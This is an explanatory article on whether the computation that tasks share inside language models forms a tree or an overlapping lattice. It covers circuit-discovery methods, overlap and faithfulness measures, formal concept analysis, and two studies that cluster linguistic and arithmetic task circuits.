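# Does the computation that tasks share inside a neural network form a tree or an overlapping lattice?

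## What does it mean for two tasks to share computation inside a network?

A large language model uses a single set of weights for many tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, recalling capital cities and adding numbers. Training, rather than an engineer, determines which parts of the network do what. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, has developed methods for finding the parts a given task depends on. After applying these methods to several tasks, researchers can ask which parts the tasks share and in what pattern.

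The sharing might be nested, like the groups in a biological classification. Two grammatical tasks would share much of their computation, each would share less with arithmetic, and a single tree could record all the sharing. The groups might instead partly overlap, for example if a part of the network that copies a word from earlier in the prompt served one grammatical task and one arithmetic task, but not the tasks most similar to either. Any single tree would then leave out some of the sharing.

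### Components, tasks and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Work on circuits builds on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding, passes it through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head can carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to the position where the model must predict a verb. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks both read from the vector and add their results to it. The vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, is therefore the sum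 of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks.

Because of this addition, every head or block can receive the output of every earlier one. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards but still popular for this kind of study.

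A component is whatever part of the network a researcher picks as the unit of comparison, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, a learned feature, or an edge. A task is a behaviour that the researcher specifies with a set of inputs and their correct outputs. A circuit is the small set of components responsible for the network's behaviour on one task. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) say that a circuit generally makes up no more than 5% of the model. They expect that removing the circuit should destroy performance on the task, and that removing everything else should leave performance intact.

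Tasks are hard to define, because different data sets for what looks like the same task can give different circuits. In indirect object identification, a much-studied task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for GPT-2 circuits found on one version of this task and tested on others, where 1 means full recovery of the model's performance. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored only 0.07 on sentences of that kind, and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

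### How researchers find a circuit

To study subject-verb agreement, for example, a researcher writes two inputs that differ only in the feature that matters for the task. The model should predict "are" after the clean input, "The keys on the cabinet", and "is" after the corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet". The researcher then measures the contrast with a metric such as the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones.

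In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both inputs, stores the activations, then runs the clean input again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the metric falls, the component mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and use it to show what the behaviour needs. They call the reverse denoising, where the researcher pastes clean activations into a corrupted run to find what is enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers could set activations to zero instead, but zero may lie far outside the values that the rest of the network normally receives, so performance can collapse even when the component was unimportant. For a similar reason, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend corrupted prompts that resemble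 ordinary ones.

Patching every edge takes one run of the model per edge, which is slow for GPT-2 small and hopeless for larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with an estimate. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · g

where z and z′ are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted input, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, that is, how steeply the model's error on the task changes as that input changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once. The weakness is that a slope at a single point can mislead: where the curve happens to be flat, an important edge scores near zero. In the 2024 experiments of Hanna and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless until they had grown to 1,000 edges. The other methods escaped the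 trap by giving a high score to one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block. Their remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input; five points sufficed. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. Rival methods exist. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, also covers search methods such as ACDC, which prune edges without the linear approximation.

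The last step is to decide how many edges to keep. Researchers usually rank edges by the absolute size of their scores, so that edges working against the right answer count too, and keep those at the top. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle keep the smallest number that recovers at least 85% of the full model's performance. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, also use that rule, but take the top 2.5% of edges for their main results. The choice affects every later comparison, because the 85% rule yields circuits of very different sizes, while a fixed percentage may include unnecessary edges in the circuit for an easy task.

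### Three measures of sharing

Once two tasks have circuits, the obvious thing to do is count. Write A and B for the sets of components in the two circuits. Their overlap, also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union (IoU), is

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

and recall is the share of one circuit that the other contains:

recall(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Suppose task A's circuit has 10 edges, task B's has 40, and 8 edges belong to both. The two circuits contain 42 distinct edges, so the overlap is 8/42, or 0.19. The difference in size limits this figure. Even if B's circuit contained all of A's, the overlap would be only 10/40, or 0.25. Recall shows how uneven the sharing is, since B's circuit contains 8/10 of A's edges and A's contains only 8/40 of B's.

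How much overlap counts as high depends on the unit the circuits are made of. In GPT-2 small, two random circuits of 325 edges each, about 1% of the total, would share three edges on average. That is an overlap of 0.005, so an edge overlap of 0.1 is far above chance. There are few whole heads and MLP blocks, and many tasks use each one, so circuits made of them overlap heavily almost regardless of the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between such circuits in one family of models, but almost no overlap between circuits made of neurons in the same models.

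Cross-task faithfulness drops the counting and asks whether one task's circuit can do the other task's work. The researcher runs the model on task A's clean inputs, leaves only the edges of B's circuit intact, and feeds every other edge its activation from A's corrupted inputs. Nothing from task B enters except the list of edges to spare, a point that Kisako and colleagues take care to make. The score is

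faithfulness = (m_B − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the full model's metric on A's clean inputs, m₀ its metric on A's corrupted inputs, and m_B the metric with only B's circuit intact. In the invented case, let the full model score 3 on clean inputs and −1 on corrupted ones. If it scores 0.2 with only B's 40 edges intact, the faithfulness is 1.2/4, or 0.30. The result is not a percentage in the strict sense. It falls below 0 if the borrowed circuit does worse than the corrupted model, and rises above 1 if it does better than the full one, which can happen when the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

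B's circuit lacks two of A's ten edges. If those two edges carried most of the relevant signal, a faithfulness of 0.30 is plausible. If they were minor, the model might score 2.6, and the faithfulness would be 0.90. Overlap and recall are the same in both cases because they weight every edge equally.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared the circuit for naming a country's capital with the circuit for hypernymy, or naming the category a thing belongs to (diamonds are gems). The circuits' overlap was 0.58 at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. Size probably explains part of this difference, since the hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others and also did moderately well on several unrelated tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness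 had a strong correlation of 0.86, but much of it came from pairs with the highest or lowest overlap, and overlap predicted little for the pairs in between.

Faithfulness is probably a better guide than the other measures to whether two mechanisms do the same work, but it also has problems. *CircuitKIT* warns that the result depends on what replaces the missing components (zeros, averages or values from other inputs), and that changing the replacement can even reverse the ranking of methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found that faithfulness favoured the circuit that did worse on held-out tests in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs in one group of comparisons, and in 2.5% to 16.2% in another. Cross-task faithfulness is also hard to represent as a tree, because a tree has one distance between any two tasks and faithfulness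 gives two numbers, one in each direction.

An overlap score that weighted each edge by its importance would combine the strengths of both approaches. Hanna and colleagues tried such scores in pilot experiments for their 2025 paper and got nearly the same value for every pair of circuits. They blame the attribution scores, which rank edges roughly correctly but are poor estimates of the size of each edge's effect.

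### The proposal of a task tree

*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, a sketch that Kaarel posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2024, suggests that a model's tasks form a tree. It comes with a warning that little time went into the writing. On this view, a model combines simple algorithms for specific tasks with a classifier, or a family of classifiers, that determines which algorithms to run on a given input. Some pairs of tasks will share more computation than others, and one might arrange all the tasks in a taxonomic tree in which the distance between two tasks measures how much computation they share. The simplest tree has a single level, with one classifier for all inputs and a separate algorithm for each task, but Kaarel thinks this is unlikely. The post cites theoretical work by Saxe and colleagues in support of the tree shape, along with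 conceptual reasons that it does not list.

If a network sorts its inputs by successive decisions, coarse ones before fine ones, then two tasks share every step until they diverge, which forms a tree. The earliest steps are the hardest for circuit methods to detect. The clean and corrupted inputs both belong to the same task, so a component that recognises the task gives much the same output on both, and patching it changes little. The post makes this point about the best-known circuit for indirect object identification. A tree built from circuits may therefore omit some of the earliest steps that tasks share.

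The post gives several reasons for wanting the tree. With the tasks in a hierarchy, an interpretability researcher could choose a level of description to suit the purpose, a few broad abilities for one application and many narrow ones for another. The hierarchy would also show which abilities a developer can remove without damaging others. Kaarel's example is a model that should help to design vaccines but not biological weapons. Learning either skill probably follows nearly the same path, with a fork close to the end. To unlearn weapon design without harming vaccine design, one can go back along the weapons branch as far as the fork and no further, so an early fork allows deep removal and a late one only a superficial kind. Going deeper damages other abilities in order of their distance from the target. (The post adds that a system able to learn efficiently for itself might simply rediscover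 what developers had removed.)

That reasoning depends heavily on the shared computation forming a tree. If components serve tasks in several families at once, there is no single fork to stop at, and removing one ability may harm another that the tree places far from it while leaving nearby ones intact.

The post allows for structures other than a tree. It mentions fuzzy clustering, in which an item can belong to several groups, and some of the toy data sets it proposes have tasks that do not nest. It also says that the data sets researchers use to specify tasks may cut across the divisions the model makes, and that this is plausibly the normal situation. A commenter who liked the project as a whole went further and doubted that we should expect a tree in general, since a network might represent the relations between tasks in some other form. The same commenter wondered whether there is a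 sharp line between recognising a task and carrying it out, or whether it is "all just tasks all the way down". The commenter accepted that it is up to the doubter to find a set of tasks that a tree does not describe naturally, but gave no example.

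## When is the sharing a tree, and when is it a lattice?

The circuits for several tasks can be written as one table, with a row for each component and a column for each task. A cell is 1 if the component belongs to that task's circuit and 0 otherwise, so each row gives the set of tasks that use one component. Whether the sharing forms a tree depends only on how these sets relate to each other.

### Nested families

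An invented table has seven components and four tasks: matching a verb to its subject, matching a pronoun to its noun, recalling capital cities, and addition.

| Component | Verb agreement | Pronoun agreement | Capitals | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

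For any two rows, either the components have no task in common or one component's tasks all lie inside the other's. A collection of sets with this property is a nested family, or in mathematicians' language a laminar one. It corresponds to a single tree:

- all four tasks (a)
  - verb agreement, pronoun agreement and capitals (b)
    - verb agreement and pronoun agreement (c)
      - verb agreement (d)
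      - pronoun agreement (e)
    - capitals (f)
  - addition (g)

We can draw the tree by putting each set directly under the smallest other set that contains it. No set has two possible places, because any two sets that contain it share tasks, so one of them must lie inside the other. Conversely, suppose we start with a tree of tasks and let each component serve all the tasks below some point in it. Two components' sets are then nested if one point is at or below the other, and disjoint otherwise. So the sharing is a tree exactly when the rows form a nested family.

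The property fails when two rows cross, meaning that one task uses both components, another uses only the first, and a third uses only the second. A crossing requires at least three tasks, so comparing two tasks can show how much they share but not whether the sharing forms a tree.

A component that only one task uses can never cross another component, because that task is either inside the other component's set or outside it. A component that every task uses cannot cross another either, because its set contains all the others. The shared backbone is therefore only the root of the tree, however large it is. If the table had 100 components like a instead of one, the circuits for verb agreement and addition would have an overlap of 100/104, or 0.96, but the tree would have the same shape. So the high overlaps between circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are not evidence for or against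 a tree. Whether the sharing is a tree depends only on the components that serve several tasks but not all of them.

### Trees and semilattices

In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander used the same condition to criticise planned towns. His sets are parts of a city that work together, such as a traffic light, a newsrack and the pavement between them, where people waiting to cross read the headlines. He calls a collection of sets a tree if any two of them are either nested or wholly separate. It is a semilattice if, whenever two sets in the collection overlap, the elements they share also form a set in the collection. For example, the newsrack is part of both the traffic-light unit and the drugstore behind it, and we can recognise it as a unit in its own right.

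Every tree is also a semilattice, because the semilattice rule applies only to partly overlapping sets and a tree has none. The alternative to a tree is therefore an overlapping lattice, in which at least two sets partly overlap.

Alexander thought the difference in how many groups each structure allows mattered even more than the overlap itself. Besides the single elements, a tree on 20 elements can have at most 19 groups, while a semilattice can have more than 1,000,000. In general, a tree on n tasks allows at most n − 1 groups of two or more tasks, and a semilattice allows up to 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is every possible one. With four tasks the limits are 3 and 11. The invented table above already has three such groups, so a fourth would have to cross one of them. Alexander also warned that overlap can be just chaos ("A garbage can is full of overlap"). Crossings in a component-by-task table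 rule out an exact tree, but they do not show that the overlapping groups are meaningful.

*A city is not a semilattice either* (Harary and Rockey, 1976) criticises Alexander's terms and sets out the standard definitions, which are based on order. Applied to groups of tasks, a lattice must have, for any pair of groups, a smallest group that contains both and a largest group that lies inside both. A semilattice needs only one of these. Harary and Rockey argued that cities are neither trees nor semilattices, since even a grid of streets has a more general structure. They also complained that Alexander never settled what his units were, since they are traffic lights and people in one example and whole neighbourhoods in another.

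The complaint about units also applies to neural networks, because the choice of component can change whether the sharing forms a tree. Suppose components d and g in the table are two parts of one attention head, and the researcher counts whole heads. That head serves verb agreement and addition, so it crosses both b and c, and the sharing no longer forms a tree. Coarse units can also hide crossings. In the extreme case, treating the whole network as one component always gives a useless tree.

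### Four tasks that cross

Alexander asks the reader to remember four objects: an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball. Some people will pair the two fruits and the two balls. Others will go by shape and pair the orange with the tennis ball and the watermelon with the football. Each way of pairing them forms a tree, but the two ways combined do not.

The same thing happens when tasks combine two independent choices. For example, an invented network can add or copy numbers written as digits ("7") or words ("seven"), which makes four tasks. Two of its 16 components serve all four tasks, each operation has four of its own, and each format has three.

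| Components | Adding in digits | Adding in words | Copying in digits | Copying in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 backbone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 adding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 copying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 digits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 words | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Size of circuit | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Two tasks with the same operation share six components, and two with the same format share five. Tasks that differ in both share only the backbone. There are four groups of exactly two tasks, as well as the group of all four, which is already more than a tree allows. Each operation crosses each format:

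| Sets that cross | Task in both | Task in the operation's set only | Task in the format's set only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and digits | Adding in digits | Adding in words | Copying in digits |
| Adding and words | Adding in words | Adding in digits | Copying in words |
| Copying and digits | Copying in digits | Copying in words | Adding in digits |
| Copying and words | Copying in words | Copying in digits | Adding in words |

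The adding and copying components do not cross each other, because no task does both, and the same goes for digits and words. Each of the eight operation components does cross each of the six format components, which makes 48 crossing pairs out of a possible 120, so every component outside the backbone is cross-cutting. A tree can split these tasks by operation or by format, but not by both. Clustering software would still draw a tree, split by operation, because tasks with the same operation share six components, while tasks with the same format share five.

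### The lattice in any table

The rows of a table do not always satisfy Alexander's rule. In the crossed example, the adding set and the digits set overlap in one task, adding in digits, but no component serves that task alone. Alexander's own first illustration is not a semilattice by his definition either, because it includes the sets 123 and 234 but not their common part, 23.

Formal concept analysis fills such gaps and produces a lattice from any table of zeros and ones. It builds on a kind of lattice that Rudolf Wille introduced in 1982. The procedure takes a group of tasks, lists the components that all of them use, and then lists every task that uses all of those components. This final list of tasks, which may be larger than the original group, forms a "formal concept" together with the shared components.

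Take the two adding tasks. They have six components in common, and no other task uses all six, so the pair is a concept. Adding in digits and copying in words have only the backbone in common. All four tasks use the backbone, so the procedure returns all four, and the original pair is not a concept. The whole table gives ten concepts:

- the group of all four tasks, with 2 common components
- the two pairs with the same operation, with 6 each
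- the two pairs with the same format, with 5 each
- the four single tasks, with 9 each
- the empty group, which by convention goes with all 16 components because no task uses every one.

These groups form a lattice when ordered by inclusion. The task of adding in digits is directly below two groups, the adding pair and the digits pair, whereas in a tree it would be directly below only one.

Even a perfectly nested table gives a lattice whose branches meet again at the bottom, in the empty group, so one has to remove an end point before asking whether a concept lattice is a tree. Mao (2016), in *Characterizing trees in property-oriented concept lattices*, explains that if the whole lattice counts, only a single unbranched chain is a tree. Mao proves a test for a related lattice that combines sets by union, where the branches meet at the top. With the top removed, that lattice is a tree exactly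 when, for any two objects in the table, one has all the attributes of the other or the two together have every attribute. This is the nested-family condition applied to the zeros in the table instead of the ones. Mao credits Bělohlávek and colleagues with similar results for Wille's lattices.

We can test whether the component-by-task table gives a tree by comparing pairs of rows. If every two rows are nested or disjoint, any two components share either all of one component's tasks or none. Formal concept analysis then adds no new branching group, and the lattice without its bottom is the tree, provided that no task uses every component. Comparing rows saves a lot of work, because the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the size of the table, while the number of pairs of rows grows only with the square of the number of components.

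The same reasoning can find the trees inside a lattice that is not a tree. Priss's *Representing Median Networks with Concept Lattices* (2013) describes how biologists do this when they reconstruct evolution from genetic differences. Two attributes are compatible if one lies above the other in the lattice or if they meet only at the bottom. A set of mutually compatible attributes gives a maximal tree if no other attribute is compatible with all of them. The crossed example has two maximal trees, both of which keep the backbone. The tree by operation also keeps the eight operation components, for a total of 10 of the 16 components, and the tree by format also keeps the six format components, for a total of 8.

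In biology, a history may still be a tree even though the table has a crossing, because the same mutation can occur twice. Priss gives an invented example of mice that differ in size and colour. If some white mice became small before any turned brown, then large and small mice must have turned brown separately. Priss also simplifies the lattice for a set of human mitochondrial lineages by splitting three of the mutations into two versions each, as if the versions had arisen independently. Interpretability researchers need more evidence before splitting a head this way, because a head that appears in two circuits is a single head. Splitting it in the table makes sense only if it does something different in each task.

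### Exactly a tree, mostly a tree, or a useful tree

The claim that a network's tasks form a tree can vary greatly in strength. If it means that the sharing is exactly a tree, a single crossing refutes it, and a single mistake in the table can produce a crossing. For example, if a circuit-finding method wrongly put component c from the nested table into the addition circuit, c would serve verb agreement, pronoun agreement and addition, and it would cross b. Circuits also depend on how many edges the researcher chooses to keep. Real measurements are therefore unlikely to show an exact tree even if the network's sharing is nested.

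It is more plausible that the sharing is mostly a tree, with a few exceptions. One way to test this is to measure how many components fit the best tree, counting only those that serve several tasks but not all. In the crossed example, the tree by operation fits 8 of these 14 components (57%) and the tree by format fits 6 (43%). With the two so close, it would be odd to call either one the structure of the network. Counting every component would inflate the figure, because components that serve all tasks or only one fit any tree. The best tree fits 10 of all 16 components in the example (63%), and adding 84 components to the backbone would raise this to 94%, though the operations and formats would cross exactly as before.

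A tree can also be a useful summary when the sharing is not a tree. *Extracting and Visualizing Tree-Like Structures from Concept Lattices* proposes drawing trees taken from a lattice, because pictures of the full lattice become hard to read beyond a few dozen concepts. Alexander argued that nobody can picture overlapping groups in a single mental act. In experiments he ran with Huggins at Harvard, people almost always found a way to see overlapping patterns as trees, even when seeing the overlap would have helped them with the task. This tendency is a good reason to draw trees, but it also means that the fact that a tree looks natural is weak evidence that it is correct.

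How useful the summary is depends on what it is for. Kaarel wanted a task tree partly to predict which abilities a developer can remove without harming others, and in the crossed example the tree by operation would mislead the developer. Suppose the developer disables the seven components that adding in digits uses outside the backbone. Adding in words loses four of its nine components, which fits the tree, since it puts the two adding tasks next to each other. But copying in digits loses three components and copying in words loses none, even though the tree puts them equally far from adding in digits.

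## What task trees have been drawn from language models?

Researchers drew trees of tasks before anyone looked for circuits in large language models. In 2018, Amir Zamir and colleagues published Taskonomy, a computer-vision project that compared 26 tasks a network can perform on a photograph, such as estimating depth, finding edges and recognising objects. They trained a network for each task, measured how much the features learned for one task helped with the others, and clustered the tasks by these transfer scores. The resulting tree had separate groups for tasks about three-dimensional shape, flat patterns and the contents of the scene. Because each task had its own network, the tree shows which tasks need similar information, but not whether one network would use the same parts for them.

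Two recent studies draw trees from the circuits that a single language model uses for different tasks, so they bear more directly on the question of shared computation.

### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues wanted to know whether language models keep their knowledge of language separate from the abilities that people exercise through language. Many neuroscientists think the human brain does this, since the regions that respond to both grammar and word meaning respond little to mathematics or to reasoning about other people's beliefs. The study calls the first kind of ability formal and the second functional, and it has five tasks of each kind:

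- **Formal:** subject-verb agreement; matching a pronoun to a gendered noun; hypernymy; choosing between "never" and "ever", which is a test of negative polarity items; and the wug test, where the model gives the plural or singular of an invented word (one trult, two trults).
- **Functional:** indirect object identification; entity tracking, where the model recalls which object is in which box; coloured objects, where it recalls the colour of an object in a list; greater-than, where it completes "from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year; and naming a country's capital.

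The trees also include the reverse of the last task, naming the country from its capital, for a total of eleven tasks. The researchers used 500 examples per task and five models with two to eight billion parameters, each from a different family. They set the size of each circuit by the 85% rule and averaged the comparisons over the five models, so the trees may not match any single model.

Hanna and colleagues report in an early preprint that the median overlap between two circuits was 0.11. Pairs of formal tasks had a median of 0.15, slightly above the 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and for mixed pairs. Nearly all the overlaps were higher than chance, but few were large. The two capitals tasks, which are almost identical, reached 0.43. Indirect object identification, entity tracking and coloured objects had an average overlap of 0.27 with each other, perhaps because all three require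 keeping track of things mentioned earlier. Leaving out the connections common to every circuit lowered the overall median only to 0.10.

The researchers gave each task a profile, a list of its overlaps with all the tasks, and applied hierarchical clustering to the profiles. The clustering starts with each task in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one is left. This produces a dendrogram, a tree in which the height of each join shows how dissimilar the two groups are. The researchers drew a second tree from recall and a third from cross-task faithfulness.

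| Profiles made from | Main groups in the tree | Formal tasks separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Wug test, verb agreement and negative polarity, joined next by greater-than; indirect object identification, coloured objects and entity tracking, joined next by hypernymy; the two capitals tasks | No |
| Recall | The formal tasks with greater-than and, more loosely, the two capitals tasks | Imperfectly |
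| Cross-task faithfulness | All five formal tasks; greater-than, indirect object identification, coloured objects and entity tracking; the two capitals tasks | Yes |

Greater-than and hypernymy both change sides between the first tree and the third. Circuit size plausibly explains the change for hypernymy, whose circuit is large, as are those of the three functional tasks it joins in the overlap tree. A large difference in size keeps overlap low, and the average circuit for verb agreement has only 0.71% of the model's edges, while the one for coloured objects has 3.00%. Size also affects recall, because large circuits contain many of the edges in any other circuit.

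Cross-task faithfulness shows the clean split between formal and functional tasks that the researchers were looking for, but the scores are small. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the two directions between the groups. So a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. The tree separates the groups because the formal tasks have similar score profiles, and most of those scores are low.

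The split holds when the unit of comparison changes. The researchers repeated the analysis with circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, and again with circuits made of neurons. Both times, the overlaps showed no sign of a distinct formal group, but the faithfulness trees grouped all the formal tasks together. This is unlikely to have happened three times by chance, though the three analyses use the same tasks and models, so they are not independent.

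Hanna and colleagues point out that a tree based on overlap is closer to brain-imaging studies, which find the regions involved in each ability and check whether they are the same. But they would ideally also measure whether two tasks rely on a part to the same extent, which faithfulness partly does. They compare faithfulness to experiments in which people do two tasks at once. If performance suffers, the tasks probably compete for the same brain resources.

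The revised preprint of August 2025 has the same two main results and adds a possible explanation. Formal tasks may draw on a broad pool of mechanisms, with no task needing all of them and some tasks solvable with more than one selection from the pool. If so, a circuit for one formal task could do fairly well on another even though the two tasks' own circuits have few edges in common. Such a pool is compatible with the faithfulness tree, but it does not imply that the sharing is nested. One mechanism might serve verb agreement and the wug test, and another might serve the wug test and hypernymy. These two groups of tasks would overlap without either containing the other, although all three tasks belong to the formal branch. The final paper appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026.

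Arithmetic does not fit into these trees. In a side experiment on Llama-3 8B, the circuit for simple sums did not overlap especially highly with the circuit for any other task, even greater-than, which involves comparing numbers.

### Arithmetic and language

Kisako and colleagues looked at arithmetic in more detail. Their ten tasks separate the ability a task needs from the symbols that appear in it:

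| Task | Example input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 2 × 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Arithmetic in words | two times one plus three | five |
| Word problems | a short story about selling eggs | 18 |
| Spelling out | 2 × 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |
| Writing a formula | two times one plus three | 2 × 1 + 3 |
| Arithmetic parsing | which part of 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first | 2 × 5 |
| Sentence parsing | the head word of the lowest phrase in "many students study" | students |
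| Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Pronoun agreement | Maria said that | she |
| Hypernyms | Roses, and other | flower |

They used 500 pairs of inputs per task and five models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For the main results, every circuit consisted of the top 2.5% of edges. Unlike Hanna and colleagues, they drew a separate tree for each model. They built the profiles from cross-task faithfulness and joined groups by Ward linkage, which at each step merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups.

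In these trees, arithmetic and linguistic tasks mostly separate, and the trees for the five models agree moderately well. The circuits for arithmetic in digits and in words have similar profiles and a relatively high overlap, as do the circuits for spelling out a formula and for writing one. The circuits for verb agreement, pronoun agreement and hypernyms also tend to score relatively well on each other's tasks. Word problems fall between calculation and the two transcription tasks, but their position is hard to interpret because the models solve few of them. Llama-3.1-8B gets 11.4% right, and the best of the five models gets 36.8%.

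The scores behind the trees are more uneven than a division into two families suggests. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, with a row for each circuit and a column for each task it has to perform:

| Circuit | Arithmetic in digits | Spelling out | Arithmetic parsing | Sentence parsing | Verb agreement | Hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
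| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Arithmetic parsing | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Hypernyms | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The separation is much stronger in one direction than in the other. The arithmetic circuit is useless for verb agreement, with a score of −0.01, but the verb-agreement circuit scores 0.24 on arithmetic and the hypernym circuit scores 0.29. Arithmetic's own circuit recovers only 0.60 of the model's performance on arithmetic, so the hypernym circuit does almost half as well.

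Sentence parsing also has links outside the linguistic family, which grouping tasks by subject matter would miss. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for writing a formula scores 1.14 on sentence parsing, close to the 1.26 that sentence parsing's own circuit scores. The circuits for verb agreement, pronoun agreement and hypernyms score between −0.05 and 0.11 on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, both transcription circuits score 0.64 on sentence parsing, compared with 0.75 for its own circuit. The link with writing a formula is again lopsided, since the sentence-parsing circuit scores only 0.20 on that task in Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B.

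Four of the tasks resemble the invented example of adding and copying, in that the model either calculates or transcribes and its input is in either digits or words. The operation seems to matter far more than the format. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for arithmetic in words scores 0.61 on arithmetic in digits, slightly above that task's own circuit. It scores 0.59 on writing a formula, where the input is also in words, and 0.57 on spelling out, where the input is in digits. If components for reading number words were important, we might expect a larger gap between these last two scores. But the small gap is limited evidence, because a transcription task always involves both formats, one in the input and the other in the answer. A component that handles digits could be used in both transcription tasks as well as in arithmetic in digits, so tasks could still share components by format as well as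 by operation without producing a gap.

### The task that floats

Arithmetic parsing is the hardest task to place in the trees. It does not consistently join either the arithmetic or the linguistic tasks, and Kisako and colleagues describe it as "floating". It is sometimes close to sentence parsing, the other task about structure, but the two circuits do poorly on each other's tasks (0.14 and 0.18 in the table above). One would expect it to be near arithmetic, because working out 6 + 2 × 5 requires knowing which part to calculate first. The researchers suggest that models may instead do arithmetic without a parsing step, by combining memorised answers with many rough heuristics.

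The scoring method may also contribute. The main experiments score only the first token, so for the answer "2 × 5" the model needs only to favour "2". When the researchers scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, the circuits for verb agreement, pronoun agreement and hypernyms did worse on arithmetic parsing. Some of their apparent success at the task probably came from getting just the first number right. This check reused the circuits found with first-token scores, so we do not know whether scoring whole answers during the search would have produced different circuits.

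Circuit size also affects the groupings. At 2.5% of edges, the circuit for spelling out in Qwen3-8B recovers 0.98 of the model's performance on that task, while the circuit for arithmetic recovers 0.60 on its own task. The spelling-out circuit probably has spare edges, which may help it with other tasks. When the researchers used 5% of edges, the broad pattern stayed much the same. They also tried an adaptive size, set by the 85% rule. The circuits for spelling out and writing a formula then did worse on other tasks, and some groupings changed, including the relation between spelling out and word problems. The division between arithmetic and language, if anything, became clearer. The evidence for this broad split is therefore stronger than the evidence for the order in which tasks join below it.

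### Similar profiles and shared parts

Both studies cluster profiles, which describe how a task relates to all the tasks in the study. Neither clusters the pairwise scores directly. If s(A, k) is the score of task A in relation to task k, the distance between A and B is

d(A, B) = √( Σₖ (s(A, k) − s(B, k))² )

where the sum runs over all the tasks, including A and B themselves. The direct relation between A and B affects only two terms of the sum, so two tasks can have similar profiles without sharing much.

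This happens with arithmetic parsing in Qwen3-8B. The arithmetic circuit scores higher on arithmetic parsing than the hypernym circuit does (0.36 against 0.31), and the arithmetic-parsing circuit scores higher on arithmetic than on hypernyms (0.24 against 0.06). The direct scores therefore place arithmetic parsing nearer to arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues, however, divide each score by the score of the target task's own circuit before comparing profiles. Doing this with their published figures for all ten tasks gives a distance of 1.21 between arithmetic parsing and arithmetic in digits, and 1.11 between arithmetic parsing and hypernyms, its nearest neighbour. Arithmetic parsing and hypernyms are close largely because their circuits are both poor at word problems and transcription, while the arithmetic circuit is good at word problems and fairly good at transcription.

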